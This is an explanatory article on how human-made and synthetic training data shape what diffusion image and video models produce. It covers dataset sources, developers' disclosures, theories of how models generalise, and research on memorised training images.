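# Human-made training data and what image and animation models produce

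## Training data, and the claims made about it

Text-to-image models are programs that produce a picture from a written description, and video models do the same for short clips. Developers collect hundreds of millions or billions of existing pictures, pair each with a caption, and use the pairs to set the program's internal numbers, called parameters. They do not write rules for drawing. The pictures, clips and captions together are the training data, or corpus. People drew, painted or photographed some of the pictures, and earlier models generated others.

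Artists, studios and AI companies disagree about what follows from training models on human-made pictures. They dispute whether a model can do more than rearrange its training data. They also dispute whether human authorship of the pictures makes any difference to the model, to the law or to what anyone owes the people who drew them. They often misunderstand each other because the same sentence about training data can mean several things, and telling those meanings apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

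### How a diffusion model works

The usual design is the diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. To train one, developers begin by spoiling pictures. A digital image is a long list of numbers, and one noising step shrinks each number slightly and adds a small random amount. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Cel-Animation*, a survey of tools for drawn animation, write the step as

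$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution (the bell curve), and $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step $t$ adds. After enough steps only noise is left.

A neural network then learns to undo the damage. The training software takes a picture, picks a step $t$ at random, adds the matching amount of noise $\epsilon$, and passes the result to the network along with $t$ and the caption $c$. The network outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$, and the software adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to shrink the squared error:

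$$\left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \right\|^2$$

*Prototype-Guided Diffusion* (2025) gives the same objective without the caption. The objective includes no term for beauty, authorship or style. The network learns things about drawing because they help it predict the noise.

To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) breaks each step into a rescaled copy of the current image, a correction called the score, and a little fresh noise. The score is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the noisy data or, less formally, the direction in which a small change would make the image more probable, given the kind of images in the training data. An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the score, so the training task above is enough to learn it. The training data affects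 the output mainly through this correction, because a basic diffusion model does not look up stored pictures while it generates an image.

*Generative Models* (2026) includes a derivation showing that a condition such as a caption affects the denoising process but not the noising process. Developers can strengthen this effect, but doing so makes the outputs somewhat less varied.

In practice the network is one of several parts, each of which can have its own training data. In the common "latent" design, as described in *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024), an autoencoder compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers and later expands it again, a denoising network works on the small grid, and a text encoder turns the caption into numbers. To build a model with almost no exposure to art, Ren and colleagues trained the autoencoder from scratch as well as the denoising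 network. They also avoided CLIP, a popular text encoder trained on images paired with text, and used one trained on language alone.

Some other models learn what *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as a velocity field, which carries noise to data along a smooth path. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes a generator that predicts an image as a series of discrete codes. All these designs depend on a large captioned corpus in much the same way.

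The frames of a video must also agree with one another. The network therefore has to compare each patch with patches in other frames as well as its own, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches. The Russian developer Kandinsky Lab reached ten-second clips in *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) partly by skipping about 90% of these comparisons, which made training and generation 2.7 times faster. Developers also build video models from image models. Kandinsky Lab built its first video model, in 2023, on an existing image model with only 220,000 captioned clips, and much of what such a system can depict must therefore come from still pictures. That model generated keyframes first and then filled in the frames between them.

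### Base models and fine-tuning

Pre-training, the first and largest round of training, produces a base model. Developers or users can then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set. Kandinsky Lab pre-trained on more than 500 million general images and then fine-tuned on what it calls a "tiny" set to raise visual quality. For an earlier version of the model, expert artists picked the fine-tuning images by hand.

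A method that needs less computation leaves the base model fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, which can teach the model one style or character. Ren and colleagues trained adapters on 9 to 50 paintings per artist. A finished system may therefore be trained on two datasets, one millions of times larger than the other, and a statement about "the training data" may refer to either.

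### Where the pictures come from

The largest source is the open web. In 2022 the non-profit LAION published the best-known collection, LAION-5B, which contains about five billion links to images and the text that accompanied them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) explains that datasets of this kind usually contain links rather than the images themselves, so each developer has to download the images again. Some links stop working over time, so two models "trained on LAION" may have learned from different images.

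Ren and colleagues estimate that 32.9% of the images in LAION-Aesthetic v2 5+, a subset used to train the early model Stable Diffusion 1.4, contain artwork. That is more than 191 million images. The estimate is probably higher than the human-drawn share, because their hand count for a different dataset included sculptures, stamps and logos as artwork.

Fan-art sites are part of the open web, and people post drawings there of characters that studios own. On some of these sites, users tag each picture in detail, and developers can use the tags as captions. A model can learn a character from these drawings without training on any frames from the studio.

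Stock libraries offer licensed pictures in bulk. Getty Images (2026) reports that its generator was trained on 479 million images. Studio archives are far smaller. *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* (1937) took over 200,000 hand-drawn frames, according to Tang and colleagues, and Kandinsky Lab's corpus has about 2,500 times as many images. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, and developers of general image models normally delete near-duplicates.

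Developers also train on the output of other models. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* combines about 326 million web images with 48 million from a generator called Z-Image, so roughly one image in eight is synthetic. *Growing Visual Generative Capacity for Pre-Trained MLLMs* (2025) adds images from GPT-4o-Image, FLUX and Seedream 3.0 to a filtered version of LAION-5B. Some synthetic material comes from ordinary software instead. *Lens* (2026) uses a corpus of about 800 million images, including some made by rendering text onto backgrounds.

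Developers then filter the pictures, which changes the mix. Kandinsky Lab discards pictures with watermarks or a lot of text, and very simple ones such as plain backgrounds. The filter for simple pictures could easily remove a spare pencil drawing on white paper. Models also rewrite the captions. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes large-scale recaptioning in Chinese and English, and *Lens* reports that detailed captions make training more efficient, since vague ones make it harder for the network to learn what the words refer to. Even a corpus of entirely human-made pictures may therefore come with machine-written text.

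### What the makers disclose

Research groups often name their datasets, but companies selling finished products mostly do not, although European and Californian law now requires public summaries of training data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grades the European summaries, found 80 of them and listed 46 models for which it found none, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Imagen 4 Fast and OpenAI's Sora 2.

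The published documents vary in what they disclose about training data. Midjourney's *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) acknowledges that the company uses some copyrighted material under the US fair use doctrine, and names no dataset. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names one open dataset as an example and no commercial supplier. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists public Instagram and Facebook posts among its sources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers the origin of the data in one sentence. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its second Firefly video model describes licensed stock, commissioned footage and openly licensed images.

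| Maker | Model | Stated size | Web crawling | Model-generated images | AIAL grade (transparency / usefulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Image and video family | "billions" of items | Yes | Yes | D / D+ |
| Meta | Muse Image | Over 10 trillion tokens of images and video | Yes | Yes | C / D+ |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX 3 | Over 1 billion images, over 1 million hours of video | None of its own | Yes | B / C |
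| Adobe | Firefly Video Model 2 | Over 1 billion images, 10,000 to 1 million hours of video | None | Yes | C+ / B+ (listed as "Adobe Firefly") |
| Getty Images | Generative AI by Getty Images | 479 million images | None | None | Not listed |

None of these documents gives the share of pictures that a person drew. Getty Images describes its whole corpus as "human-created", but that includes photographs. Adobe's corpus includes output from its own Firefly Image Model 5, so a company can avoid crawling the web and still train on pictures no person made. An artist also cannot look up a particular drawing. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the Californian law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. ByteDance had not answered whether it trained Seedance 2.0 on copyrighted work when Information Age published *China's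 Seedance AI video model freaks out Hollywood*.

Sometimes even a model's maker does not know all the data behind it. Bria (2026) trained its FIBO model on 479 million licensed images, but states that the data behind the model's third-party components "is not known to Bria".

### What "the data constrains the output" can mean

The strictest reading of the claim is that a model can only produce what is in its training data. A single counterexample would refute this, but people first have to agree on what counts as one. If the training data has foxes and spacesuits but no fox in a spacesuit, and the model draws one, that shows it can do more than copy. It doesn't refute the view that a model can only recombine what it was trained on.

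A weaker claim is that a model tends towards its training data, producing common subjects easily and rare ones badly or only after much prompting. Testing this claim requires measuring how often the model succeeds, because isolated successes prove little. Developers expect some such effect. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a corpus of about 1.3 billion pairs in which products and places are the largest groups, and its developers made or gathered extra images for rare concepts.

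Artists who opt out usually want to be sure that works left out of the training data cannot appear in the output. Leaving a picture out prevents the model from learning from that file, but the model may still learn from other copies or fan drawings of the same character, and a ready-made component keeps whatever it has already learned. Later users can also train the model on the excluded works. Ren and colleagues used adapters to give a base model trained on photographs a recognisable version of particular painters' styles, and anyone with access to a model's weights and a few paintings can try the same.

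Any claim that the output is legally safe depends on the law and the particular picture, as well as on the training data. A licence can settle whether a company was entitled to train on a photograph, but a user may still describe a famous character closely enough to get something like it, or upload a picture of it for the model to edit.

These claims can be true or false in almost any combination. A model might produce images unlike any in its training data, still be strongly biased towards that data, and expose its owner to a lawsuit over one image in ten thousand.

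### What human-drawn origin can matter for

People who say it matters that humans drew the training images may mean that such images train a better model than photographs or synthetic data do. Experiments can test this claim about quality, and the artists' names are irrelevant to the result. The claim is easy to confuse with one about the value of human selection. The artists who chose Kandinsky Lab's fine-tuning images, for example, contributed their judgement, whether or not they had drawn any of the pictures.

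A claim that training data is human-made may instead be about legal rights. A living illustrator's drawing is normally under copyright, but a machine's output may not be, and Midjourney lists material "not eligible for copyright protection" as a separate category. This kind of claim depends on who owns the picture now, and the owner may not be the person who drew it.

A claim about training data may also concern what developers owe to people, such as credit, payment or a request for consent. An employee who signed over the rights to her drawings may have a moral claim but no legal one. Engravings by an artist who died in 1800 are free for anyone to use and may be excellent training material.

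### One sentence from an invented studio

An animation studio might announce that its new model "was trained only on our animators' drawings" even though it had downloaded a base model that another company trained on 500 million web images, and had then trained an adapter on 40,000 drawings from its own archive.

The sentence is true only if "model" means the adapter, whose added weights were set using only pictures by the studio's animators. The whole system that produces the pictures also learned from about 500 million images from other sources. If asked for a motorcycle, which no animator at the studio ever drew, the system may well produce one in the house style, because it learned what motorcycles look like from the web and took the line and colour from the archive. It may also produce a rival studio's character if the base model learned it, and owning the archive gives the studio no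 rights over that character.

The drawings may still have mattered a lot to quality, because without them the motorcycle would not look like the studio's work. The studio owns them under its employment contracts, so the animators probably cannot sue. Nobody asked the retired animators, though, and readers cannot tell this from the announcement.

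## How a finite set of images limits what a model can draw

A powerful enough diffusion model, perfectly optimised on a fixed set of images, produces one of those images every time, as Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. Working models do draw new pictures, so they must fall short of their training objective. How they fall short determines how tightly the training images limit them, and researchers have offered several competing explanations.

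### What perfect training would produce

For a finite training set there is an exact formula for the score, the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image more probable. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, write it as a sum of pulls, one towards each training image. With some symbols changed, it is

$$\nabla \log p_t(\phi) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i(\phi)\,\left(a\,y_i-\phi\right)$$

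$$W_i(\phi) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|\phi-a\,y_i\|^2/2s\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\|\phi-a\,y_j\|^2/2s\right)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the noisy image at step $t$, as a list of pixel values, and $p_t$ is the probability density of noisy images at that step. There are $N$ training images, and $y_i$ is the $i$-th. The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ measures how much of the original image survives. It is the product of $1-\beta$ over all the noising steps so far, and it falls from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. By step $t$, noising has multiplied each training image's pixel values by $a=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and added noise with variance $s=1-\bar\alpha_t$. The double bars mean the sum of squared pixel differences.

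Each bracket points from the current noisy image to one shrunken training image. The weight $W_i$ is the probability that the noisy image was made by adding noise to training image $i$, assuming the training image was picked at random. The weights sum to 1. When the noisy image is near one training image, that image gets more weight and pulls the noisy image closer, which raises the weight again. As the noise falls, the exponentials grow steeper, and soon a single training image has nearly all the weight.

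The smallest example has two "images" of one pixel each, with values −1 and +1. The weight on +1 simplifies to

$$W_{+1}(\phi)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-2a\phi/s)}$$

Suppose the noisy pixel is at 0.5. When $\bar\alpha=0.5$, $a$ is about 0.71 and $s$ is 0.5, so the weight on +1 is about 0.80. The best guess at the clean value is the weighted average of the two training values, about 0.6. When $\bar\alpha=0.9$, $a$ is about 0.95 and $s$ is 0.1. The weight now exceeds 0.999, and the best guess is +1 to three decimal places.

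If the sampler adds no fresh noise, a pixel that starts above zero ends at +1 and one that starts below zero ends at −1. No pixel ends at 0.3, even though 0.3 lies between the two training values. Only a pixel at exactly zero would be pulled equally toward both, and random noise has no chance of landing exactly there.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, showed the same behaviour in real pictures. They added a little noise to test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs 32 pixels square. A trained network removed much of the noise and kept each picture's coarse structure, while the ideal formula replaced the picture with its nearest neighbour in the training set. At high noise levels the two gave similar results.

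Trained networks therefore depart from the ideal mostly when little noise is left. At that stage, the noisy training examples cluster tightly around each training image, leaving almost no examples in the gaps between clusters. The training objective barely constrains the network's output in those gaps, so other factors determine what it draws there.

### Patches from many images

Kamb and Ganguli explain this by the structure of the network. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Such a network is local, meaning that the correction to a pixel depends only on nearby pixels. It is also equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts, the output shifts in the same way, so the network treats a patch the same wherever it lies.

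They then derived the best score that a network with these restrictions could learn. The formula keeps its shape, but it compares patches where the ideal score compares whole images:

$$M_t[\phi](x) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{u\in P} W_u(\phi_x)\,\left(a\,u_0-\phi(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is one pixel, $\phi(x)$ is its current value, and $\phi_x$ is the patch of the noisy image around it. $P$ contains every patch of that size from every position in every training image. For a patch $u$ in $P$, $u_0$ is its central pixel and $W_u$ is its weight, computed as before from the squared differences. Each pixel's value moves towards the central pixels of the training patches that most resemble its surroundings, and pixels far apart can follow patches from different training images. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

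A model with equivariance but not locality could produce only whole training images shifted sideways or up and down. If it had locality but not equivariance, it could mix patches from many images, but each patch would stay in its original position.

A model that can recombine patches of its training images has many more possible outputs than one that can only copy whole images. With two training images, each cut into four patches, a model that copies whole images has 2 possible outputs. If patches can mix but must keep their places, there are two choices for each of four places, or 16 outputs. If any of the eight patches can go in any place, there are $8^4$, or 4,096. Cutting each image into 16 patches instead raises the last two figures to 65,536 and about $10^{24}$.

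These counts are upper limits because the patches in the actual theory overlap, with one centred on every pixel, so neighbouring patches must be consistent with each other. Kamb and Ganguli proved that each pixel in a finished output equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They illustrate this with a training set of one all-black image and one all-white image, and patches three pixels square. The possible outputs are the black-and-white patterns in which every pixel has the majority colour of the three-pixel square centred on it. A great many patterns besides the two training images meet that condition.

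In this example, the model can produce whole images that are not in its training data, but each pixel must have a colour found in that data, so no output contains grey. Any network that followed the theory exactly would be limited to the colours in its training images, but real networks follow it only approximately.

The patches also shrink during generation. Kamb and Ganguli measured which input pixels affected a given output pixel in trained networks, and found that this region was wide at the start but less than about five pixels across near the end. The general layout of a picture therefore comes from large, blurred regions of training images, and the detail from very small ones. They trace a familiar fault to the small late patches. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, because parts of the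 image more than a few pixels apart developed separately and nothing ensured the right number of limbs. The formula produced the same faults from the same starting noise.

### How well the patch theory fits

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the formula and a trained network the same noise and comparing the resulting pictures. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for an exact match and 0 for a prediction no better than a flat average. Their summary reports median values of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each of four datasets, and their breakdown by network type ranges from 0.89 to 0.96. No earlier theory had predicted individual outputs of a trained image generator so closely.

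Many generators also use attention layers, which let any part of an image affect any other part in a single step and so break the assumption of locality. On a CIFAR-10 network with attention, the median r² was 0.77. The network often seemed to turn part of the jumble that the patch theory predicted into a recognisable object and to smooth the background behind it. The ideal score, which can only output a training image, reached 0.48 on the same test. A moderately high r² is therefore weak evidence that two images match in subject or drawing, because similar light and dark areas can produce much of that value even when the images show different things.

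The test images were only 28 or 32 pixels on a side. The models took no text prompts and did not work on compressed grids, as large generators do. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch sizes in trained networks before their formula could predict the outputs, so the theory does not explain why the patches have those sizes.

### Network design or image statistics

Lukoianov and colleagues argue that the patch sizes come from the training pictures. Nearby pixels in photographs tend to have much more similar values than distant ones, and any network that removes noise well will use this. In their tests, a convolutional network and a transformer, whose attention layers cover the whole image, relied on similar local regions of CIFAR-10 pictures. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portrait photographs, a convolutional network relied on regions that were not local. A pixel near one eye depended on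 pixels around the other eye, because the eyes in a portrait vary together.

The researchers also deliberately changed the statistics of the training data by adding a faint W to every CIFAR-10 training image, always in the same position but in a random colour. A network trained on the altered set developed W-shaped regions of dependence, although nothing in its design favours that shape.

Their explanation builds on a classical tool called the Wiener filter, the best noise remover that uses only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. For an image $\phi$ with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ it is

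$$D(\phi)=\mu+\Sigma\,(\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\phi-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average training image, $\Sigma$ is the covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The filter breaks an image into independent patterns of variation. Where the training images vary by an amount $\lambda$ along a pattern, it keeps the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ of what it finds there. With noise of variance 1, it keeps 80% of a pattern with variance 4 and 20% of a pattern with variance 0.25. Unlike the ideal score, the filter contains no individual training images, only their average and covariance.

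Lukoianov and colleagues used this filter to decide which pixels a patch-style formula should compare, then measured how well several formulas predicted a trained network's output. The table gives the average r² over 128 samples. The last row compares two networks of the same design that started training from different random settings.

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
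|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Patch mosaic | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches set by image statistics | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second trained network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The patch mosaic scores only 0.30 on CIFAR-10 here, against about 0.90 in Kamb and Ganguli's own tests. Differences in networks, calibration and averaging probably explain much of the gap, which suggests that neither set of figures would hold for another model. Even the best formula does far worse than a second network, so all these accounts leave out much of what networks learn.

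An earlier experiment suggests that a network's design matters as well as its training images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) applied the same random rearrangement to the pixels of each of 100,000 face photographs. The shuffled faces contain exactly the same information, and a Wiener filter would remove noise from them equally well. The trained network did much worse on them than on ordinary faces, so its design must suit pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related. Lukoianov and colleagues accept that design affects quality, but consider it less important than the data.

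*Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) places the rival formulas in a single framework, in which each output pixel is a weighted average of training pixels and the formulas differ in how they set the weights. Which account is right still matters for choosing training images. If image statistics determine what a model can separate, a set of character sheets with every figure centred and facing forward would probably tie distant features together, as the portraits did, and more varied poses would leave the model freer to recombine them.

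Researchers also disagree about what the model recombines. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) proposes that models learn features in a hierarchy, with large features built from smaller ones, and compose new images by the same rules. On this view, a model might learn that a face has two eyes, which a mosaic of small patches cannot guarantee. The theory predicts an abrupt change partway through generation, and experiments on images and text confirmed it. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, a physics conference talk, also reports a narrow stage of generation in which purely local methods must fail.

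Local methods may still describe the early stages well. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, studied how distant pixels come to depend on one another in convolutional networks. At first the dependence spread like Brownian motion, the random drift of particles in a fluid, and a few numbers could describe it. They confirmed this on a simple grid of +1s and −1s and on handwritten digits. The particular training patches became important later, when the image settled towards the nearest ones.

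### Two models with no images in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tested how much individual training images matter. They shrank celebrity photographs to 80 pixels square, removed near-duplicates, and trained two networks on sets that had no pictures in common. They then gave both networks the same starting noise.

With 1 to 100 pictures in each set, each network reproduced its own training images, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which did not resemble the pictures in either set. Networks trained on bedroom photographs behaved similarly, although those trained on only 100 photographs combined patches from their training images. Even with 100,000 faces, the two networks sometimes followed the same path from the starting noise for about half the process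 and then produced different faces.

The experiment was small by current standards, but its logic is strong. Replacing all 100,000 photographs with different ones barely changed the output, so no single photograph can have had much effect on it.

The overall statistics of the training set had a large effect. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, repeated the experiment with convolutional networks and transformers, using two sets of 30,000 faces. They found that a Wiener filter computed from either set predicted much of what the networks drew. Two large random samples of the same kind of picture have almost the same average and covariance, so the two filters are almost identical. When Wang and colleagues instead divided the pictures so that these statistics differed, the networks' outputs were much less alike.

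The filter explains only part of the agreement. The theory built on it also predicts which starting noise will make the two networks disagree most. For one type of network trained on 30,000 faces, that prediction had a correlation of only 0.33 with the actual disagreements, which were also much larger than the theory allows.

The agreement between the two models shows that no single drawing was necessary, but it doesn't show whether an illustrator's whole body of work was. A random split of a large collection puts about half of a prolific illustrator's work into each set, so both models can learn the illustrator's style. Testing whether the whole body of work was necessary requires leaving out all of it, as the experiments on models trained without art attempt to do. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had also removed repeated pictures, and repetition is one of the main reasons that large models sometimes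 reproduce specific images.

### Where copying gives way to new images

How many training images a model needs before it stops copying them depends on the network and the size of the pictures. In Wang and colleagues' tests on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of faces, models trained on 1,000 or fewer images mostly reproduced them, while models trained on 3,000 or more did not. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that larger pictures need more training examples, although the number grows more slowly than the picture size.

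Just above the threshold, limited data causes a different problem. Wang and colleagues' models produced smooth, average-looking faces when trained on 3,000 images, an effect that disappeared at about 30,000. Their theory explains this by treating a small dataset as extra noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the real noise variance is 0.1 and the dataset makes the filter behave as if it were 0.2. The fraction the filter keeps falls only from 98% to 95% for a strong pattern with variance 4, but from 50% to 33% for a faint pattern with variance 0.1. Faint patterns carry the fine detail, so fine detail takes the most images to learn. In drawings, the width and texture of a line are fine details, so a model trained from scratch on a small archive would probably learn its colours and poses before its linework.

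Whether a model copies its training images also depends on how long it trains. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained networks on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and recorded when the error on unseen images began to diverge from the error on training images, a sign that copying has begun. The number of training steps before this happened was proportional to the number of training images and inversely proportional to the number processed at each step. The onset of copying therefore depends roughly on how many times training passes over each image.

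Marion and Wu conclude that large models do not copy most of their training data because developers stop training long before copying would begin, and they call the question "largely resolved". If the number of training steps before copying begins stayed proportional to the number of images, a set of a billion images would take about 490,000 times as many steps as a set of 2,048, with the same number of images per step. Two earlier groups had found the same proportional rule. However, Marion and Wu tested only an eightfold range of dataset sizes, and they acknowledge that some of their findings may not carry over to larger models.

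The same rule suggests that small datasets are risky. Someone fine-tuning a model on a few dozen paintings can train it on each one thousands of times in an afternoon. None of these experiments used LoRA adapters, which have far fewer weights to store pictures in, so the threshold for an adapter could be quite different. An animation archive may also be riskier than its frame count suggests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

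Buchanan and colleagues use the size of the model to explain the change from copying to generalising. They generated artificial data from a known number of clusters so they could calculate how well each strategy would do. A small model that memorises can store only some of the training points and does badly on the rest, whereas a model that has learned the clusters does fairly well on all of them. A larger model can store more points, and above a certain size memorising gives the lower training error. They proposed that trained models switch to copying at that size, and their calculation accurately predicted the switch in experiments.

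Marion and Wu doubt that network size can explain what happens in practice, because the networks in ordinary use are large enough to memorise their training sets. In their tests, larger networks began copying sooner but produced better pictures before that point. More training images also improved the pictures, but delayed the copying. The two accounts may apply to different situations, since one concerns models too small to store all their training images and the other concerns training that stops early.

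### What remains disputed

Marion and Wu think the important open question is what a model learns before it starts copying. They distinguish novelty, which means not copying, from fidelity, which means matching the quality and variety of real images. A model could achieve perfect novelty by producing pure noise, or perfect fidelity by copying a picture.

The usual measures do not distinguish new pictures from copies. Researchers often judge an image model by its FID, a score that compares the overall statistics of its outputs with those of a reference set. Marion and Wu found that FID was almost the same whether they compared the outputs with training images or with unseen ones, even while the model was shifting from new pictures to copies. A good FID therefore does not show that a model draws anything new. On CIFAR-10, FID also improved, worsened and improved again during training, and they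 could not explain why. Similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, did not show this pattern.

Researchers also disagree about how to define a copy. Buchanan and colleagues count an output as memorised if it is much closer to one training image than to the next closest. Marion and Wu use a separate network to compare images and count a similarity score above 0.6 as a copy. The two tests might give different results for a drawing that reproduces a character in a new pose, and neither measures the similarity that would concern the character's owner.

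Text prompts add another difficulty, since most of this theory describes models that generate pictures without them. Marion and Wu suggest testing models on unseen prompts to separate novelty from fidelity.

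## When a model copies training images or overuses common features

A model that generates mostly new images may still reproduce a few from its training data. Researchers call this memorisation when an output matches all or a recognisable part of a training image more closely than the general patterns in the data explain. These cases are hard to find because nobody can compare every possible output with every image in a large training set.

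### How researchers search for copies

The best-known search for copied training images appears in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, January 2023). It looked for copies in Stable Diffusion, using a training set of 160 million images. Later papers usually cite it under the name of Nicholas Carlini, another lead author.

The researchers expected the model to be most likely to copy images that were repeated in its training data, so they looked for duplicates first. Because comparing every pair of full-size images would have taken far too much computation, they used CLIP to reduce each image to a list of 512 numbers and compared the lists, which also let them find near-duplicates. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most repeated images, 175 million in all.

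Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so the researchers suspected a copy if at least 10 of the 500 pictures generated for a caption were nearly identical. Simple pixel comparisons often matched unrelated pictures with grey backgrounds, so they cut each picture into 16 tiles and judged the match by the pair of tiles that differed most.

They then compared the suspects with the training images, using the distance

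$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two images and $d$ is the number of values in each. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and anything up to 0.15 counted as a copy. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG typically moves it by about 0.02. The search found 94 copies, and a check by eye of the 1,000 strongest candidates raised the total to 109.

This is a strict test. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, they got an entirely recognisable one, but it did not count as a copy because the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away.

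A fixed threshold works badly on very small pictures. When the researchers tried a threshold of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images. They therefore checked whether an output was unusually close to one training image compared with the 50 nearest ones. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of the dataset, generated about a million pictures, and found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

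### What the 2023 search found

The 109 copies from Stable Diffusion are about one for every 3,200 captions, even though the researchers had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Copies came most often from images that appeared at least 100 times in the training data. A hundred appearances is still less than one image in a million, so a picture can repeat often enough for the model to store it while remaining a tiny share of the data. The researchers caution that their results overstate how much repetition copying requires, because they searched for repeated images.

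Few of the copied images were drawings. Photographs of recognisable people made up 58%, products for sale 17%, and logos and posters 14%. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often a model copies an illustration.

Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger Google model that was not public. Using the 1,000 most repeated images, they found 23 copies. That rate is not directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, because that search went much further down the list of repeated images. A separate test, using images unlike anything else in the training data, allows a better comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of its 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual. The researchers suggest that Imagen copied more because it was larger and trained for longer on a smaller dataset.

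### Later models

Developers responded by deleting duplicate images from the training data, which helps. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey that draws on the same experiments, describes a clear link between how often an image repeats and how easily researchers can extract it.

Deduplication does not remove every copy, however. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4 with far less computation than the earlier search. Some were what Webster calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training image exactly but differ in the rest. To spot one, a researcher has to find the original and mask out the parts that changed. Models whose developers had removed duplicates still produced template verbatims. A shop's photographs of the same T-shirt with 200 different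 prints would create this kind of problem, since a duplicate filter might keep all 200 even though the shirt, pose and background are the same in each.

These tests also depend on material that companies rarely release for commercial models. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods relied on such things as known captions, access to the training set and several models trained on different parts of it. An outside researcher's failure to find copied images is therefore weak evidence that a model copies nothing.

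### Favouring training images without copying them

A network can also treat its training images differently without reproducing any of them. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorisation. They added the same amount of noise to training images and to unseen images, then measured how well networks restored each group. At noise level $\sigma$ the relative gap is

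$$G(\sigma)=\frac{L_{\text{unseen}}(\sigma)-L_{\text{training}}(\sigma)}{L_{\text{training}}(\sigma)}$$

where $L$ is the average squared error. If the error is 0.010 on training images and 0.012 on unseen ones, $G$ is 0.2, so the network does 20% worse on pictures it did not train on. The gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller datasets.

This difference can reveal whether an image was in the training data. Nasr and colleagues used it to identify 71% of the training images for CIFAR-10 models while wrongly flagging only 1% of other images. A model may therefore retain traces of most of its training images even though it can reproduce only a few.

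Kaiser and Kollmann also compared each partly finished output with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar unseen images of the same class. With more training and larger networks, the outputs became more similar to the training images without becoming less similar to the unseen ones. Pictures can thus become better examples of their kind while moving closer to the training data. Kaiser and Kollmann cite earlier work by Garnier-Brun and colleagues in which outputs moved closer to the training data while the error on unseen images was still falling. Stopping training when that error starts to rise, a common precaution against copying, may therefore come too late to prevent this milder shift towards the training data.

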